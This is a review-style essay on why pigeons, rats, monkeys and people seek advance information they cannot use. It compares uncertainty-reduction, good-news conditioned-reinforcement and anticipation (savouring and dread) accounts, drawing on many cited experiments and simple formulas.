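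Adding the sure payment to the experiment is less helpful because choosers have other feelings about risk. A monkey that loves big prizes will prefer both gambles to the sure payment, which could hide a dislike of uncertainty. The risk-seeking monkeys in the 2024 study are therefore weak evidence against the first claim.

If uncertainty is unpleasant, information should be worth more before a long wait. It was for the mice, but that result has other explanations. Some animals and people also seek uncertainty. The Japanese macaques, for example, came to prefer a moderately unpredictable puppet. People who avoid learning the score of a recorded match also choose to stay uncertain until they have watched it.

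The balloon players' behavior doesn't fit either claim neatly. They paid for information that left them feeling worse, so they were not simply paying for pleasure. They may have felt an urge to know, which could be strong even if satisfying it is unpleasant. Experimenters could test this by asking people how they feel before they are offered an answer and again after they get it or are refused it. If not knowing is what bothers people, those who are refused should feel worst.

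### Paying for news of a certainty

People paid 0.72 cents for information about safe offers, which is hard to explain on this view. All four stacks were the same height, so anyone who looked at them already knew the result. Yet people paid about two-thirds as much for this information as they did when the outcome was uncertain. In the formula, that payment is the fixed bonus *c*, which should be zero if people pay only to reduce uncertainty about their winnings.

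Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that people wanted confirmation that the money would reach their accounts, or simply liked to see an extra cue. The first suggestion is plausible because an uninformative offer ended with a question mark even when the amount was certain, and people had to trust that the computer was counting correctly. The monkeys could tell that they had received their reward because the juice was in their mouths. If people paid for confirmation, they should stop paying the 0.72 cents when they receive each payment immediately or can watch a running total.

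Alternatively, some people may have misread the instructions and thought that the informative colour paid more. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people who correctly reported what the colours meant in a questionnaire after the experiment also paid for news of certainties. The price people paid still rose with uncertainty, whether or not they paid for such news. A liking for good news could also be responsible, as it probably was when Li's monkeys uncovered a cue that merely confirmed a reward. If so, people should pay more for news of a guaranteed seven coins than of a guaranteed five.

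### Pigeons that prefer long odds

Results from pigeons fit the view less well. In 1999 Roper and Zentall gave pigeons a choice between an informative and an uninformative option with the same chance of food, and varied that chance. The pigeons chose the informative option 98 per cent of the time when the chance of food was 12.5 per cent, but only 68 per cent of the time when it was 87.5 per cent, although the uncertainty is the same in both cases, whether measured by entropy or standard deviation. Uncertainty is greatest at 50 per cent, so on this view the preference should have been strongest there, but it was weaker than at 12.5 per cent. The pigeons did care about the cues, since they would peck up to 16 times for informative ones when a single peck would have produced the others.

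Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, found something similar when they showed the good-news cue on half of the visits to the informative option, then a quarter and finally an eighth. These reductions cut the entropy by nearly half and the food from that option by three-quarters, but the pigeons still strongly preferred it.

Other experiments with pigeons have had different results. Ajuwon and colleagues note that González and colleagues did find a preference that grew with uncertainty. *Pigeons' Preferences for Stimulus Information* (1977) found stronger preferences when the chance of food was above 50 per cent than when it was equally far below, the reverse of Roper and Zentall's result.

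A defender of the view could say that information stands out more when food is scarce. If pigeons compare options by the ratio of their values, a fixed bonus for information makes more difference to an option that rarely gives food than to one that usually does. This would explain Roper and Zentall's result but not the 1977 one. A defender could also add a term to the formula that lets expected reward change the value of information, but its sign would have to differ between the two experiments. The sign also varied in the 2024 study, where the term was positive for two monkeys, negative for one and indistinguishable from zero for the fourth.

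A defender of this view could also accept that pigeons are different. Ajuwon and colleagues think the evidence for a desire to reduce uncertainty is strongest in people and macaques, and inconclusive for animals in general.

Researchers sometimes also support the view by pointing to how much food animals give up to choose the informative option. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* treats such large sacrifices as a strong reason to suspect that reducing uncertainty is a primary reinforcer. In their goldfish study, Ajuwon and colleagues make the related point that a cue that is attractive only because it has come with food would have to outweigh the food itself. But information would also have to outweigh the food. Pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it gives them 80 per cent less food, a larger sacrifice than anyone has reported in rats.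 Yet the preference has most clearly failed to follow uncertainty in pigeons. The size of the sacrifice shows that something about the cues is very attractive to these birds, but it is poor evidence that the knowledge attracts them.

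## The view that animals work for signals of good news

Pigeons may choose the informative option for its good-news cue rather than for knowledge. The cue always comes before food, so it becomes a conditioned reinforcer. If the birds also learn to pay little attention to the bad-news cue, the good-news cue adds more to the option's appeal than the bad-news cue takes away, so they choose it. According to Ajuwon and colleagues, an advantage of this explanation is that the animal only has to learn which colours go with food, without grasping anything as abstract as uncertainty.

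Wyckoff was already working towards a theory of this kind in the 1950s. Other psychologists disagreed about what makes the good-news cue attractive. Edmund Fantino attributed its appeal to how much it shortens the expected wait for food, while Thomas Zentall attributed it to the contrast between the cue and what the animal had expected a moment earlier. These additions matter because the simplest version of the theory, in which a cue is attractive in proportion to the food that follows it, cannot explain what pigeons do.

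### Twenty per cent against fifty

In 2010 Jessica Stagner and Zentall gave eight pigeons a choice between two white discs. A peck at either disc changed its colour for ten seconds, and then food either came or didn't. The informative disc turned one colour a fifth of the time, which was always followed by food, and another colour the rest of the time, which never was. The uninformative disc also turned one of two colours, but food followed each colour half the time.

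By the twelfth session the pigeons were choosing the informative side 97 per cent of the time, although they got 60 per cent less food than they could have had. When the experimenters swapped the sides, the birds followed the informative colours. Later, Stagner and Zentall changed the procedure so that food followed each of those colours a fifth of the time. The birds then chose that option on only 12 per cent of trials. They could evidently tell which option gave more food, and they chose it once the colours no longer predicted whether food would come. McDevitt, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *When good news leads to bad choices*, review many experiments with the same pattern.

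To see what the theory has to explain, let v(p) stand for the pull of a cue that leads to food with probability p. If a bird weighs each cue by how often it appears, the two options are worth:

informative option = 0.2 × v(1) + 0.8 × v(0)

uninformative option = v(0.5)

If cues attracted pigeons in proportion to the chance of food, the informative option would score 0.2 and the uninformative one 0.5, so the pigeons should have preferred the uninformative one. For them to prefer the informative option, a sure cue has to attract them more than five times as strongly as a 50 per cent cue, although it leads to only twice as much food. Smith and colleagues' pigeons still preferred the informative option when its good-news cue appeared on an eighth of visits, which would require the sure cue to attract them more than eight times as strongly.

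All this assumes that the bad-news cue has no effect. It appeared on four visits out of five in Stagner and Zentall's experiment, so even a mild dislike of it would add up. If it repelled the birds half as strongly as a 50 per cent cue attracts them, the sure cue would have to attract them more than seven times as strongly as the 50 per cent cue to explain their preference.

### Why bad news does not cancel good news

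Several experiments suggest that pigeons take little notice of bad news. In one that McDevitt and colleagues describe, pigeons chose between certain food and a 50 per cent chance of food with cues that showed whether it was coming. They chose the uncertain option 54 per cent of the time. The experimenters then left the discs dark for five seconds between the bird's peck and one of the cues, without changing the total wait for food. When the darkness delayed the good-news cue, the birds shifted strongly towards the certain food. When it delayed the bad-news cue, their choices hardly changed. If the bad-news cue had punished the choice of the uncertain option, delaying it should have weakened the punishment and led the birds to choose that option more often.

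The length of the wait after bad news doesn't seem to matter either. Marcia Spetch and colleagues varied it from 5 to 55 seconds and found no effect on choice. Dinsmoor had suggested that animals look at a good-news cue and turn away from a bad-news one. But Stagner and colleagues found that pigeons kept their preference when the bad news was a diffuse light that they could not avoid by turning away. Jennifer Laude and colleagues found that the bad-news cue had some inhibiting effect early in training, which faded as the preference for the informative option grew.

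Bad news may still deter pigeons slightly. A few experimenters, including Jwaideh and Mulvaney (1976), reported that the birds would respond in ways that kept a bad-news cue from appearing. Bad news seems to deter rats more. Trujano and colleagues linked rats' choices that earn more food in this kind of task to a lasting deterrent effect. That effect could be one reason Ojeda's rats gave up on early news when it meant losing a lot of food.

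### The same cue after a gamble and after a certainty

It is harder to explain on this view why many pigeons choose a half chance of food at least as often as certain food. The good-news cue for the half chance and the cue for certain food both mean that food is definitely coming, after the same wait. If both cues have the value v(1), the half chance is worth half as much as the certainty, however large v(1) is.

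Zentall and colleagues have argued that these birds are indifferent between the options and just peck at a favourite side. Pigeons might be indifferent if they cared about what a cue announces but not how often it appears, because both options can then produce an equally good cue. The experiment with the dark interval counts against this. Delaying the cue for certain food did not substantially change the birds' choices, but delaying the good-news cue changed them a lot, so the two cues were not equally attractive. Also, when the psychologist Stephen Kendall swapped the sides in the original studies of this choice, most birds switched sides to keep choosing the option with a half chance of food.

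How strongly a cue attracts an animal must therefore depend on what the animal expected before seeing it. Stagner and Zentall proposed that the attraction depends on the contrast between that expectation and what the cue signals. A pigeon that picks the 20 per cent option expects food with a probability of 0.2, so the good-news cue raises its expectation by 0.8 and the bad-news cue lowers it by 0.2. The cue on the certain option does not change the pigeon's expectation.

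But contrast alone gives no surplus. The rise of 0.8 happens on a fifth of visits and the fall of 0.2 on four-fifths, so they cancel on average, as prediction errors always do when expectations are accurate. The theory works only if bad surprises count for less than good ones. Even if a bird ignores bad surprises entirely, good surprises add an average of only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the expected food of 0.2, for a total of 0.36, which is still less than 0.5. To be indifferent, the bird would also have to count good surprises at nearly twice their size.

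If rises in the chance of food counted at exactly twice their size, pigeons would be indifferent between a signalled 50 per cent chance and certain food, which is close to what they did. But they would only barely prefer a signalled 20 per cent chance to an unsignalled 50 per cent one (0.52 against 0.50), whereas in fact they chose the 20 per cent chance almost every time. Zentall's idea that pigeons neglect how often a cue appears could explain this. They would then respond to the whole rise of 0.8, and the factor of five from the simple sum would be unnecessary. Pigeons also preferred signalled food to an unsignalled 75 per cent chance equally strongly whether the signalled chance was 25 or 50 per cent, which supports the idea.

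This could also explain why Roper and Zentall's pigeons cared most about the cues when food was unlikely. Good news raises the chance of food by 87.5 percentage points when that chance starts at 12.5 per cent, but by only 12.5 points when it starts at 87.5 per cent. It does not explain why the pigeons in the 1977 experiment had stronger preferences when food was likely.

Animals can't completely ignore how often good news comes, because their preference has to disappear when it never does. In starlings, the preference began to weaken when the chance of food fell to 5 per cent. Contrast also doesn't explain everything that looks like a taste for good news. Li's monkeys uncovered a cue that confirmed a reward they already knew was coming, even though it held no surprise. That behaviour fits the older idea that a cue becomes attractive just by coming before reward.

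### Cues that shorten the wait

Stagner and Zentall's account of contrast depends on probabilities and has no obvious role for time, but time strongly affects what pigeons choose. They take the less profitable informative option more often as the wait for food grows from 5 to 30 seconds, with no further increase beyond that. McDevitt, Dunn, Spetch and Elliot Ludvig explain this with the Signals for Good News hypothesis, a version of Fantino's theory. Fantino proposed that a cue reinforces a choice to the extent that it signals a shorter wait for food than the average. McDevitt and colleagues instead compare the cue with what the animal could already expect from having made the choice.

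A peck on the certain option guarantees food, so the cue that follows is redundant. On the half-chance option, the good-news cue raises the chance of food from one half to certainty. The value of this cue competes with the value of the food. Because the cue arrives immediately and the food later, a longer wait reduces the food's value more than the cue's. Pigeons that discount delayed rewards steeply in other tasks also choose the option that yields less food more often, as expected under this explanation.

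*Suboptimal choice* (Dunn, Pisklak and colleagues, 2023) turns the hypothesis into a mathematical model with no free parameters. Its predictions depend only on the odds and delays in an experiment, so the modellers cannot adjust it to suit each result. The model fitted 128 results from 33 publications on pigeons and starlings very well. This is impressive, but many of the results were already known when the model was developed, and predicting results in advance is a harder test.

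*Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice* (McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test, with the same odds as Stagner and Zentall. The model predicts that pigeons will switch to the more profitable option if they have to work longer before either set of cues can appear. After a long search, any cue that might lead to food is an improvement, so the good-news cue loses its advantage and the choice should depend on the amount of food.

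The ten pigeons chose the 20 per cent option 92 per cent of the time when one peck was enough to produce a cue, but only 20 per cent of the time when their pecks took effect after an average of 30 seconds. In a second experiment, with shorter waits for food, the figures were 96 per cent when the search averaged 1.7 seconds and 6 per cent when it averaged 35 seconds. The good-news and bad-news cues removed the same doubt about food in every case, so a desire to remove that doubt cannot by itself explain why the birds reversed their preference.

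Cunningham (2019), in *A Temporal Information-Theoretic Model of Suboptimal Choice*, presents a related model, developed with Timothy Shahan, that brings back the mathematics of information in a different role. Berlyne's measure concerned whether a reward would come. This one concerns when:

temporal information = log₂(C / t)

*C* is the average time between meals over the whole session, and *t* is the average time from the cue to the food. If meals come every 80 seconds, a cue that signals food in 10 seconds carries 3 bits. If meals come every 20 seconds, the same cue carries 1 bit. The measure applies only to cues that predict food, so this is still a theory about good news. In the model, temporal information competes with the rate of food and outweighs it when the wait for food is long compared with the wait for the cue.

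Until then, rats had not seemed willing to make the extreme sacrifices that pigeons do. The model suggested that earlier experimenters might not have made rats wait long enough, and Cunningham found that rats did choose the option with less food when the wait was sufficiently long. This helps explain experiments such as *Rats’ performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue*, in which rats preferred an unsignalled 50 per cent chance to a signalled 20 per cent chance. The cues there lasted only 1.5 seconds, and the model from Dunn and colleagues also predicted that the rats would favour the richer option. Unlike pigeons, though, rats went on choosing the less profitable option as often as before when Cunningham delayed the informative cues.

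The effect of hunger also suggests that the signal's appeal comes from food. Laude and colleagues kept some pigeons at 75 per cent of their normal weight and others at 90 per cent, and offered both groups a signalled 50 per cent chance of food or an unsignalled 75 per cent chance. The hungrier birds chose the signalled option 84 per cent of the time and the others 32 per cent, so the hungrier birds got less food. A cue that gets its appeal from food could easily become more appealing to a hungrier bird. If knowing had a value separate from food, hunger should have made the birds less willing to give up food for it.

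### Losing interest during the wait

The surplus could also arise because animals undervalue the uninformative option. Beierholm and Dayan (2010), in *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in ‘Observing Behavior’*, suggest that animals must keep track in working memory of where they are in the task during the wait, and that they are more likely to lose track when they expect less. An animal that has seen the good-news cue expects a lot and stays engaged. After an uninformative cue, it expects less and sometimes loses track, so it does not properly credit the cue when the reward comes.

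Suppose an animal loses track on a tenth of its visits to the uninformative side but never after good news. With a reward worth 1 and even odds, the uninformative option comes to seem worth 0.45 instead of 0.5. The informative option stays at 0.5, because an animal that loses track after bad news misses no reward. In terms of the earlier sum, Beierholm and Dayan lower v(0.5), whereas other theorists raise v(1). They reproduced the choices of Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys this way with a standard model of learning from reward prediction errors, without assigning any value to information.

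These monkeys gave up no reward for their information, so a slight bias would have been enough. The model has more trouble explaining choices that sacrifice food. For pigeons to prefer a signalled 20 per cent chance of food to an unsignalled 50 per cent chance, they would have to lose track on more than 60 per cent of their visits to the uninformative side, but Beierholm and Dayan take disengagement to be fairly rare. They also concede that their model could not produce the strong preference some pigeons have for a half chance of food over certain food. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016) say in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* that recordings from the lateral habenula do not support the idea either. Disengagement may contribute to the preference, but it is unlikely to be the main reason pigeons give up food for information.

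### Will animals work for bad news alone?

The most direct way to test whether animals want good news or knowledge is to remove the good-news cue. Suppose a pigeon's peck turns on a red light if no food is coming and does nothing if food is coming. The bird can still learn as much as before, because no light after a peck means that food is coming. Pigeons should keep pecking if they want to end uncertainty, but stop if they want to see a good-news cue.

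Pigeons will keep responding to see a cue that signals good news, but they mostly stop when responding only shows them a cue that signals bad news. Dinsmoor reached this conclusion in a 1983 review of such experiments, and Silberberg and Fantino reached it too in 2010. In *Good news is better than bad news*, Sears, Dunn and colleagues (2022) studied options that signalled only some of the outcomes, and concluded that pigeons find bad news no worse than no news.

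A pigeon may be slow to learn from something that does not happen. If it never learned that an unlit disc meant food, its pecks would have given it less information than the experimenters intended. However, Allen (1989) found in *On conditioned reinforcing effects of negative discriminative stimuli* that pigeons can learn to work for a bad-news cue when it has a use. A failure to understand bad news therefore does not fully explain their usual indifference to it.

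These results rule out the idea that pigeons are attracted to any cue that removes uncertainty, but they do not show that uncertainty is irrelevant. In the model from Dunn and colleagues, the good-news cue has extra strength only because the animal did not know whether food was coming. The bad-news cue, or at least the possibility of it, creates that uncertainty.

Results for people are less consistent. In 1983, Fantino and Case found that people would keep observing for good news but not for bad. In 1997, Lieberman and colleagues reported that people sometimes prefer bad news to no news. Beierholm and Dayan call the findings confusing and suspect that people's expectations of control over the outcome partly explain them. A theory based only on good news has difficulty explaining why the balloon players paid to learn how much they had missed, since what they learned made them regret their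 decision.

### Rats without a good-news cue

Unlike pigeons, rats do not seem to need a conspicuous good-news cue to prefer information, though such a cue strengthens their preference. In their review, Ajuwon and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which rats preferred the informative option even when no distinct cue after their choice signalled that food was coming. The good-news cue still influenced their preference more than the bad-news cue did, as it does in most species.

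Rats would behave this way if they valued both an end to uncertainty and a cue associated with food. They would also do so if they wanted only good news and could learn to recognise it from the absence of a cue. If the bad-news cue always appears when no food is coming, its absence is a reliable sign of food and could become a conditioned reinforcer, though probably a weaker one than a light or a tone because it is harder to notice. The experiment therefore rules out theories that require a distinct good-news cue, but not a more flexible theory in which the absence of a bad-news cue can serve as good news.

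Goldfish raise the opposite difficulty, because they had no preference even though they learned what the coloured circles meant. Ajuwon and colleagues suggest that conditioning alone may not produce the preference, and that species with the preference may have evolved something more specialised. But conditioning produces a preference only if good news attracts an animal more than bad news repels it. A fish that was attracted and repelled equally would have no preference, however well it had learned the colours. The goldfish's wait may also have been too short for a preference to appear.

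An animal could have both motives. Ajuwon and colleagues note that the results from rats, and those Daddaoua and colleagues obtained from monkeys, are consistent with both operating at once. In the simplest version of this idea, the value of an informative option would be the sum of the food it brings, a bonus for good news and a bonus for the uncertainty it removes, with different weights in different species. Pigeons would give little or no weight to removing uncertainty for its own sake, while macaques would give it more, since they also sacrifice some reward to see what an option they turned down would have brought.

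Experimenters could measure other motives for seeking information separately from the desire for good news by offering an animal information about outcomes it likes equally, such as two flavours of juice. Neither cue would then be better news than the other, so an animal that still gave up some juice to learn which flavour was coming would have to want something besides good news.

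## The view that anticipation is what people value

A good-news cue may also be attractive because of the feelings it brings during the wait. Someone who learns on Monday that they have won a holiday can look forward to it all week, though bad news would give them a week to be disappointed. Economists developed this idea, starting from the more general question of why it should matter whether uncertainty ends sooner or later.

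### From timing to feelings

In ordinary decision theory, a half chance of a prize next month has the same value whether the draw takes place today or next month. In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus showed how a consistent chooser could prefer one date to the other. In a simplified version of their theory, the chooser works out what the prospect will be worth after any news that arrives today, *v*, and converts it into a value today with a function *f*. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and no prize is worth 0. If the draw takes place today, *v* will be either 1 or 0. If it takes place next month, *v* stays at 0.5 for now. The two draws are worth:

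early draw = ½ f(1) + ½ f(0)

late draw = f(0.5)

If *f* is a straight line, the early and late draws are worth the same. If f(v) = v², the early draw is worth 0.5 and the late one 0.25, so the chooser wants to know now. If f(v) = √v, the early draw is still worth 0.5 but the late one is worth about 0.71, so the chooser would rather wait. *Information and Temptation* (2023) describes a taste for useless information as the mirror image of such preferences about timing. The theory shows that wanting early news can be consistent, but it does not explain why anyone's *f* would curve either way.

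In *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, Loewenstein (1987) offered a psychological reason to care about timing by reviving Jeremy Bentham's idea that people get pleasure and pain from thinking about what is coming. He called the pleasure savouring and the pain dread. He asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay now for a kiss from a film star of their choice, or to avoid a 110-volt shock, after delays of up to ten years. On average, they would pay more for a kiss in three days than for an immediate one, and substantially more to avoid a shock in a year, or even ten years, than to avoid an immediate one. If they had simply discounted the future, they would have paid most for the immediate kiss and most to avoid the immediate shock.

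In Loewenstein's model, people are most likely to postpone a pleasure, or get a pain over with, when the experience is brief and easy to imagine. His survey of students used hypothetical choices, but he cites experiments with real shocks in which people behaved similarly, and one in which rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a delayed one. However, the students discounted gains and losses of money in the ordinary way, which makes it harder to use savouring to explain why people pay for early news about a few cents.

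Loewenstein's students valued events that were certain to happen. When an event is uncertain, savouring alone does not give people a reason to want early news, so explaining why they want it takes a further assumption. Someone with a half chance of a holiday who finds out early will savour it fully half the time. If they don't find out, they can savour it at half strength every time, which is just as good on average.

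In 2001 Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended decision theory to include feelings that people have before an outcome, such as anxiety and hope. These feelings need not be proportional to the odds. If a half chance of a holiday gives people less than half the pleasure of a certain one, they will want to find out whether they are going. If it gives more than half, they will prefer to keep hoping. The theory can therefore explain why people seek or avoid information they cannot use, but Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler pointed out a problem with it in 2006. People often avoid only bad news, but many models of this kind, as *The demand for and avoidance of information* explains, imply that someone who avoids news when they expect the worst must also avoid it when they expect the best.

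### How surprise could strengthen savouring

Iigaya and colleagues used reward prediction errors to explain why anticipation would lead animals and people to prefer knowing in advance. They proposed that unexpected good news makes savouring stronger and unexpected bad news makes dread stronger. The idea came from some of Marcia Spetch's pigeons, which pecked enthusiastically while they waited for food if they had just learned it was coming and the chance had been only 50%. The birds pecked less during the same wait if the food had been certain all along.

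Suppose a cue appears at time 0 and announces a reward *R* at time *T*. At any moment *t* during the wait, the pleasure of anticipation is:

anticipation at time t = R × e^(−ν(T − t))

The pleasure grows as the reward gets closer. If ν is small, it is already strong well before the reward arrives, and if ν is large, it appears only near the end. The model discounts each moment's pleasure at a rate γ, because later pleasures count for less, and adds up the results over the whole wait:

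A = R × (e^(−γT) − e^(−νT)) / (ν − γ)

With no wait there is nothing to savour, so *A* is zero. It rises as the wait gets longer and then falls, because most of the savouring is so far off that it hardly counts. The reward itself is worth B = R × e^(−γT), and the value of the cue combines the two:

value of the cue = (η₀ + c × |δ|) × A + B

Here η₀ is the ordinary weight of savouring, δ is the prediction error that the cue causes, and *c* sets how much a surprise adds to that weight. The model uses the absolute value of δ, so bad surprises strengthen dread just as good surprises strengthen savouring.

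The prediction error is the value of the cue minus the value of the option the chooser picked, and both values include savouring. A stronger surprise therefore makes the cue more valuable, which makes the surprise stronger still. For an option with a half chance of reward and a bad-news cue worth nothing, the option is worth half as much as the good-news cue, so δ is also half the cue's value. Solving for that value gives:

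value of the good-news cue = (η₀ × A + B) / (1 − ½ × c × A)

The top line also gives the value of a certain reward, because its cue is no surprise. A signalled 50% chance of the reward is worth half of the whole expression, so it is worth more than the certain reward whenever surprise more than doubles the value of the cue.

Iigaya and colleagues illustrated this with R = 1, ν at half of γ, and η₀ and *c* at three times γ. If time is measured in units that make γ equal to 1, these settings give the following values:

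| Wait | Certain reward (savouring + reward) | Multiplied by surprise | Signalled half chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 1.39 | 1.50 + 0.25 = 1.75 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46 | 1.29 | 0.30 |

The half chance is worth more than the certain reward for waits between about 0.47 and 3.1, and twice as much at a medium wait. The certain reward is worth more at shorter waits because there is little savouring for a surprise to strengthen, and at longer waits because discounting has removed most of the savouring.

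This result depends on the feedback between savouring and surprise. If the cue's prediction error reflected only the reward, it would be 0.5, and at the medium wait the half chance would be worth 1.25, less than the certain reward's 1.75. The feedback also makes the formula sensitive to the value of *c*. If nothing else changes, the half chance can beat certainty only if *c* is above 2, and at a *c* of 4 its value at the medium wait becomes infinite. For the signalled 20 per cent chance that Stagner and Zentall's pigeons chose, good news is rarer and more surprising, so the value at the medium wait is already infinite at a *c* of 3. Iigaya and colleagues also offer a version in which the effect of surprise levels off, and they report that it makes much the same predictions.

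The model explains several of the results with pigeons. Their preference for the less profitable option grows with the wait, which fits the idea that they need time to savour the coming reward. A dark interval before the good-news cue leaves less time for savouring, which could be why it made the cue less attractive. The model's most distinctive prediction is that the preference reverses again at very long waits, but nobody has clearly shown this.

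### Longer waits, stronger preferences

Iigaya and colleagues then tested whether people want early news more when they have longer to wait. They used erotic pictures as rewards because participants could enjoy a picture as soon as it appeared, but could not spend money until later. Fourteen heterosexual men chose between an option that immediately revealed whether a picture was coming and one that left them to find out at the end of the wait. On average, they had no preference when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but strongly preferred to find out immediately when it was 20 or 40 seconds.

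The waits had become longer during the experiment, so practice might have produced this pattern. In a second experiment, Iigaya and colleagues mixed up the order of the waits and told 31 other men the odds and the length of each wait beforehand. These men also had no clear preference when the wait was 1, 5 or 10 seconds and preferred to know when it was 20 or 40 seconds.

The researchers fitted their model to the first group's choices and were surprised to find that the prospect of no picture was about as unpleasant as the prospect of a picture was pleasant. In informal conversations afterwards, participants said they had disliked waiting after bad news. According to the fitted model, they were indifferent at short waits because savouring and dread cancelled out. Dread was concentrated in the last few seconds before the outcome, while savouring built up over a longer period, so savouring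 outweighed dread when the wait was long.

This explanation is plausible, but a dislike of uncertainty would also make people keener to learn the outcome early when the wait is longer. Iigaya and colleagues compared their model with five others, none of which included such a dislike. The comparison therefore supports boosted savouring over ordinary savouring and simple learning from rewards, but it provides little evidence about whether people were savouring at all.

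### News about losses and unpleasant noises

If people care about how the wait feels, and want to savour good outcomes, they should avoid news that might make them dread a bad one, whereas if they want uncertainty to end, they should want news about losses as much as news about wins. When the wait is very long, the desire for news should eventually weaken if people discount savouring, but keep growing if every extra moment of uncertainty is unpleasant.

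Embrey, Liew and colleagues (2020) tested both predictions in *Do you want to know a secret?*, using waits of 1 to 80 seconds. In one experiment, 40 students could win about 100 points or nothing in one block of trials, and lose about 100 points or nothing in another. They chose to find out early 63 per cent of the time, with no detectable difference between wins and losses or between short and long waits. Students who wanted news about wins generally wanted news about losses too. But 100 points were worth only 10 Australian cents, an amount few people would dread losing.

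A second experiment used outcomes that people could feel. Fifty-one people waited to learn whether they would hear ten seconds of screeching microphone feedback, and 49 others, who had not eaten for two hours, waited to learn whether they would get a chocolate. Both groups became keener to know as the wait grew:

| Possible outcome | Chose to know, 1-second wait | Chose to know, 80-second wait |
|---|---|---|
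| Unpleasant noise | 52% | 74% |
| Chocolate | 45% | 72% |

The noise result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the anticipation view, in which people would avoid hearing about something unpleasant. As the wait grew, most participants increasingly chose to know, though some increasingly chose not to. Embrey and colleagues also cite experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which people wanted to know whether they were about to get an electric shock. Knowing about a noise or a shock might be somewhat useful because it could help people brace themselves, but bracing would not help them with a loss of points.

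Later work from the same laboratory in Sydney came to similar conclusions. Liew and Newell (2021), in *Invariant information preferences across reward valence and magnitude*, found that people's desire for news hardly changed with the size of the outcome or with whether it was good or bad. *Comparing Anticipation and Uncertainty-Penalty Accounts of Noninstrumental Information Seeking* (2022) tested the two accounts against each other, which Iigaya and colleagues had not done. In three experiments, a model in which people dislike uncertainty predicted their choices better than models based on anticipation. The preference for information either stayed the same or grew as the wait got longer.

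A defender of savouring has two good replies. First, 80 seconds may be too short to detect a decline, since Iigaya and colleagues calculated that an experiment like theirs would need waits of more than 135 seconds. Second, people seem to judge outcomes relative to the alternative. If the men in the picture experiments dreaded a blank screen because they might have seen a picture, people threatened with a noise might savour the prospect of silence. Half of the possible news is then good whether it concerns noises or chocolates, so people should want both kinds of news about equally.

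That second reply protects the theory but makes it harder to test, because almost any outcome can be good news compared with something worse. It is also unclear why savouring should outweigh dread. *Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences*, a 2026 analysis of economic survey data, found that people feel more displeasure from anticipating losses than pleasure from anticipating equal gains. Unless dread fades faster than savouring or people can distract themselves from it, early news about an even gamble should make the wait worse on average.

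*A prefrontal network integrates preferences for advance information about uncertain rewards* (2021), by Jezzini, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, describes experiments in which monkeys' attitudes to advance information about punishments were distinct and separable from their attitudes to such information about rewards. This is a problem for any theory in which one general dislike of uncertainty drives both. Savouring and dread could more easily vary independently, although so could two separate desires to end uncertainty, one about rewards and one about punishments.

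### When the odds change

All of Embrey's gambles had even odds. Varying the odds is a better test, because if people savour a coming win, or like good news for any other reason, they should be keener to learn the outcome as a win becomes more likely, even when little uncertainty is left.

Caroline Charpentier, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Tali Sharot varied the odds of winning or losing a dollar. People sought information more often as a win became more likely and avoided it more often as a loss became more likely. They were willing to pay to stay ignorant, which is very difficult to explain if people only want uncertainty to end. In ScienceDaily's *How your brain decides between knowledge and ignorance* (2019), the lead author suggests that beliefs can affect people much as real events do, and that this is why some people avoid medical screening that could save their lives.

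A likely win of a dollar is also worth more on average than an unlikely one, so people might just have been more interested in valuable gambles. Another experiment, with 279 students, removed this difference by making the prize smaller as it became more likely, so that every gamble was worth 500 points on average. The students still became keener to know as a win became more likely. They became less keen as a loss became more likely, though this trend was less steady. Neither entropy nor standard deviation, the two measures of uncertainty, explains the result for wins, because entropy is highest at even odds and the standard deviation of these gambles falls as a win becomes more likely.

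In both halves of the experiment with 279 students, interest rose with the chance of the better outcome, which in a loss gamble is losing nothing. In Embrey's gambles that chance was always a half, so on this reading people should have been equally interested in wins and losses, as they were. The two sets of results therefore seem compatible, even though the 279 students cared about the odds of a loss. These students were, if anything, slightly more interested in news about losses overall. People apparently want news that is good relative to what might have happened, even if it is not good in absolute terms.

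Further evidence comes from how people choose between partly reliable sources of information. Suppose someone has an even chance of winning a prize. One source will confirm a win 25% of the time, and otherwise lower the chance of winning to a third. Another will rule out a win 25% of the time, and otherwise raise the chance of winning to two-thirds. Both reduce uncertainty by the same amount, so someone who wanted only to reduce uncertainty would have no preference between them. Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond, in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, found that people strongly prefer the first type, called positively skewed information, which offers a small chance of very good news and a larger chance of mildly bad news.

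None of this shows that people enjoy the wait, because a good-news cue that attracts people as a conditioned reinforcer would also become more attractive as good news became more likely. Experimenters could try to separate the two explanations by keeping people busy after the cue appears. This would leave the link between the cue and the reward intact but give people less opportunity to savour the reward in advance. Their desire for early news should then weaken only if it comes from savouring.

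### Savouring one prize at a time

In another experiment, 257 people received the sum of two randomly drawn prizes on each trial, but they could look at only one of the prizes in advance. For example, one prize might average 300 points and the other 210, and either might vary more. Looking at the more variable prize removes more uncertainty about the total. The averages don't affect this, because people already know them.

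The researchers who ran this experiment worked out that, under the model from Iigaya and colleagues, people should also consider only how variable the prizes are, because that model concerns surprises about the total reward. But about half of the participants responded to both the variability and the average of the prizes, tending to look at the one with the higher average. Another 18 per cent responded only to the averages and 17 per cent only to the variability.

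When 140 of the participants repeated the task with losses, they tended to look at the smaller expected loss, which suggests that they hadn't looked at the more generous prize just because large numbers are eye-catching. The researchers concluded that people savour the parts of a reward separately, and that they savour a certain prize more than its extra probability alone would justify. Dread had a less reliable effect, because the 43 people who saw the losses before any gains had no detectable preference for looking at the smaller expected loss. Participants' choices probably owe little to a mistaken belief that they were choosing which prize to receive, because they had confirmed that they understood the instructions, and they chose quite differently when their choice did determine the prize.

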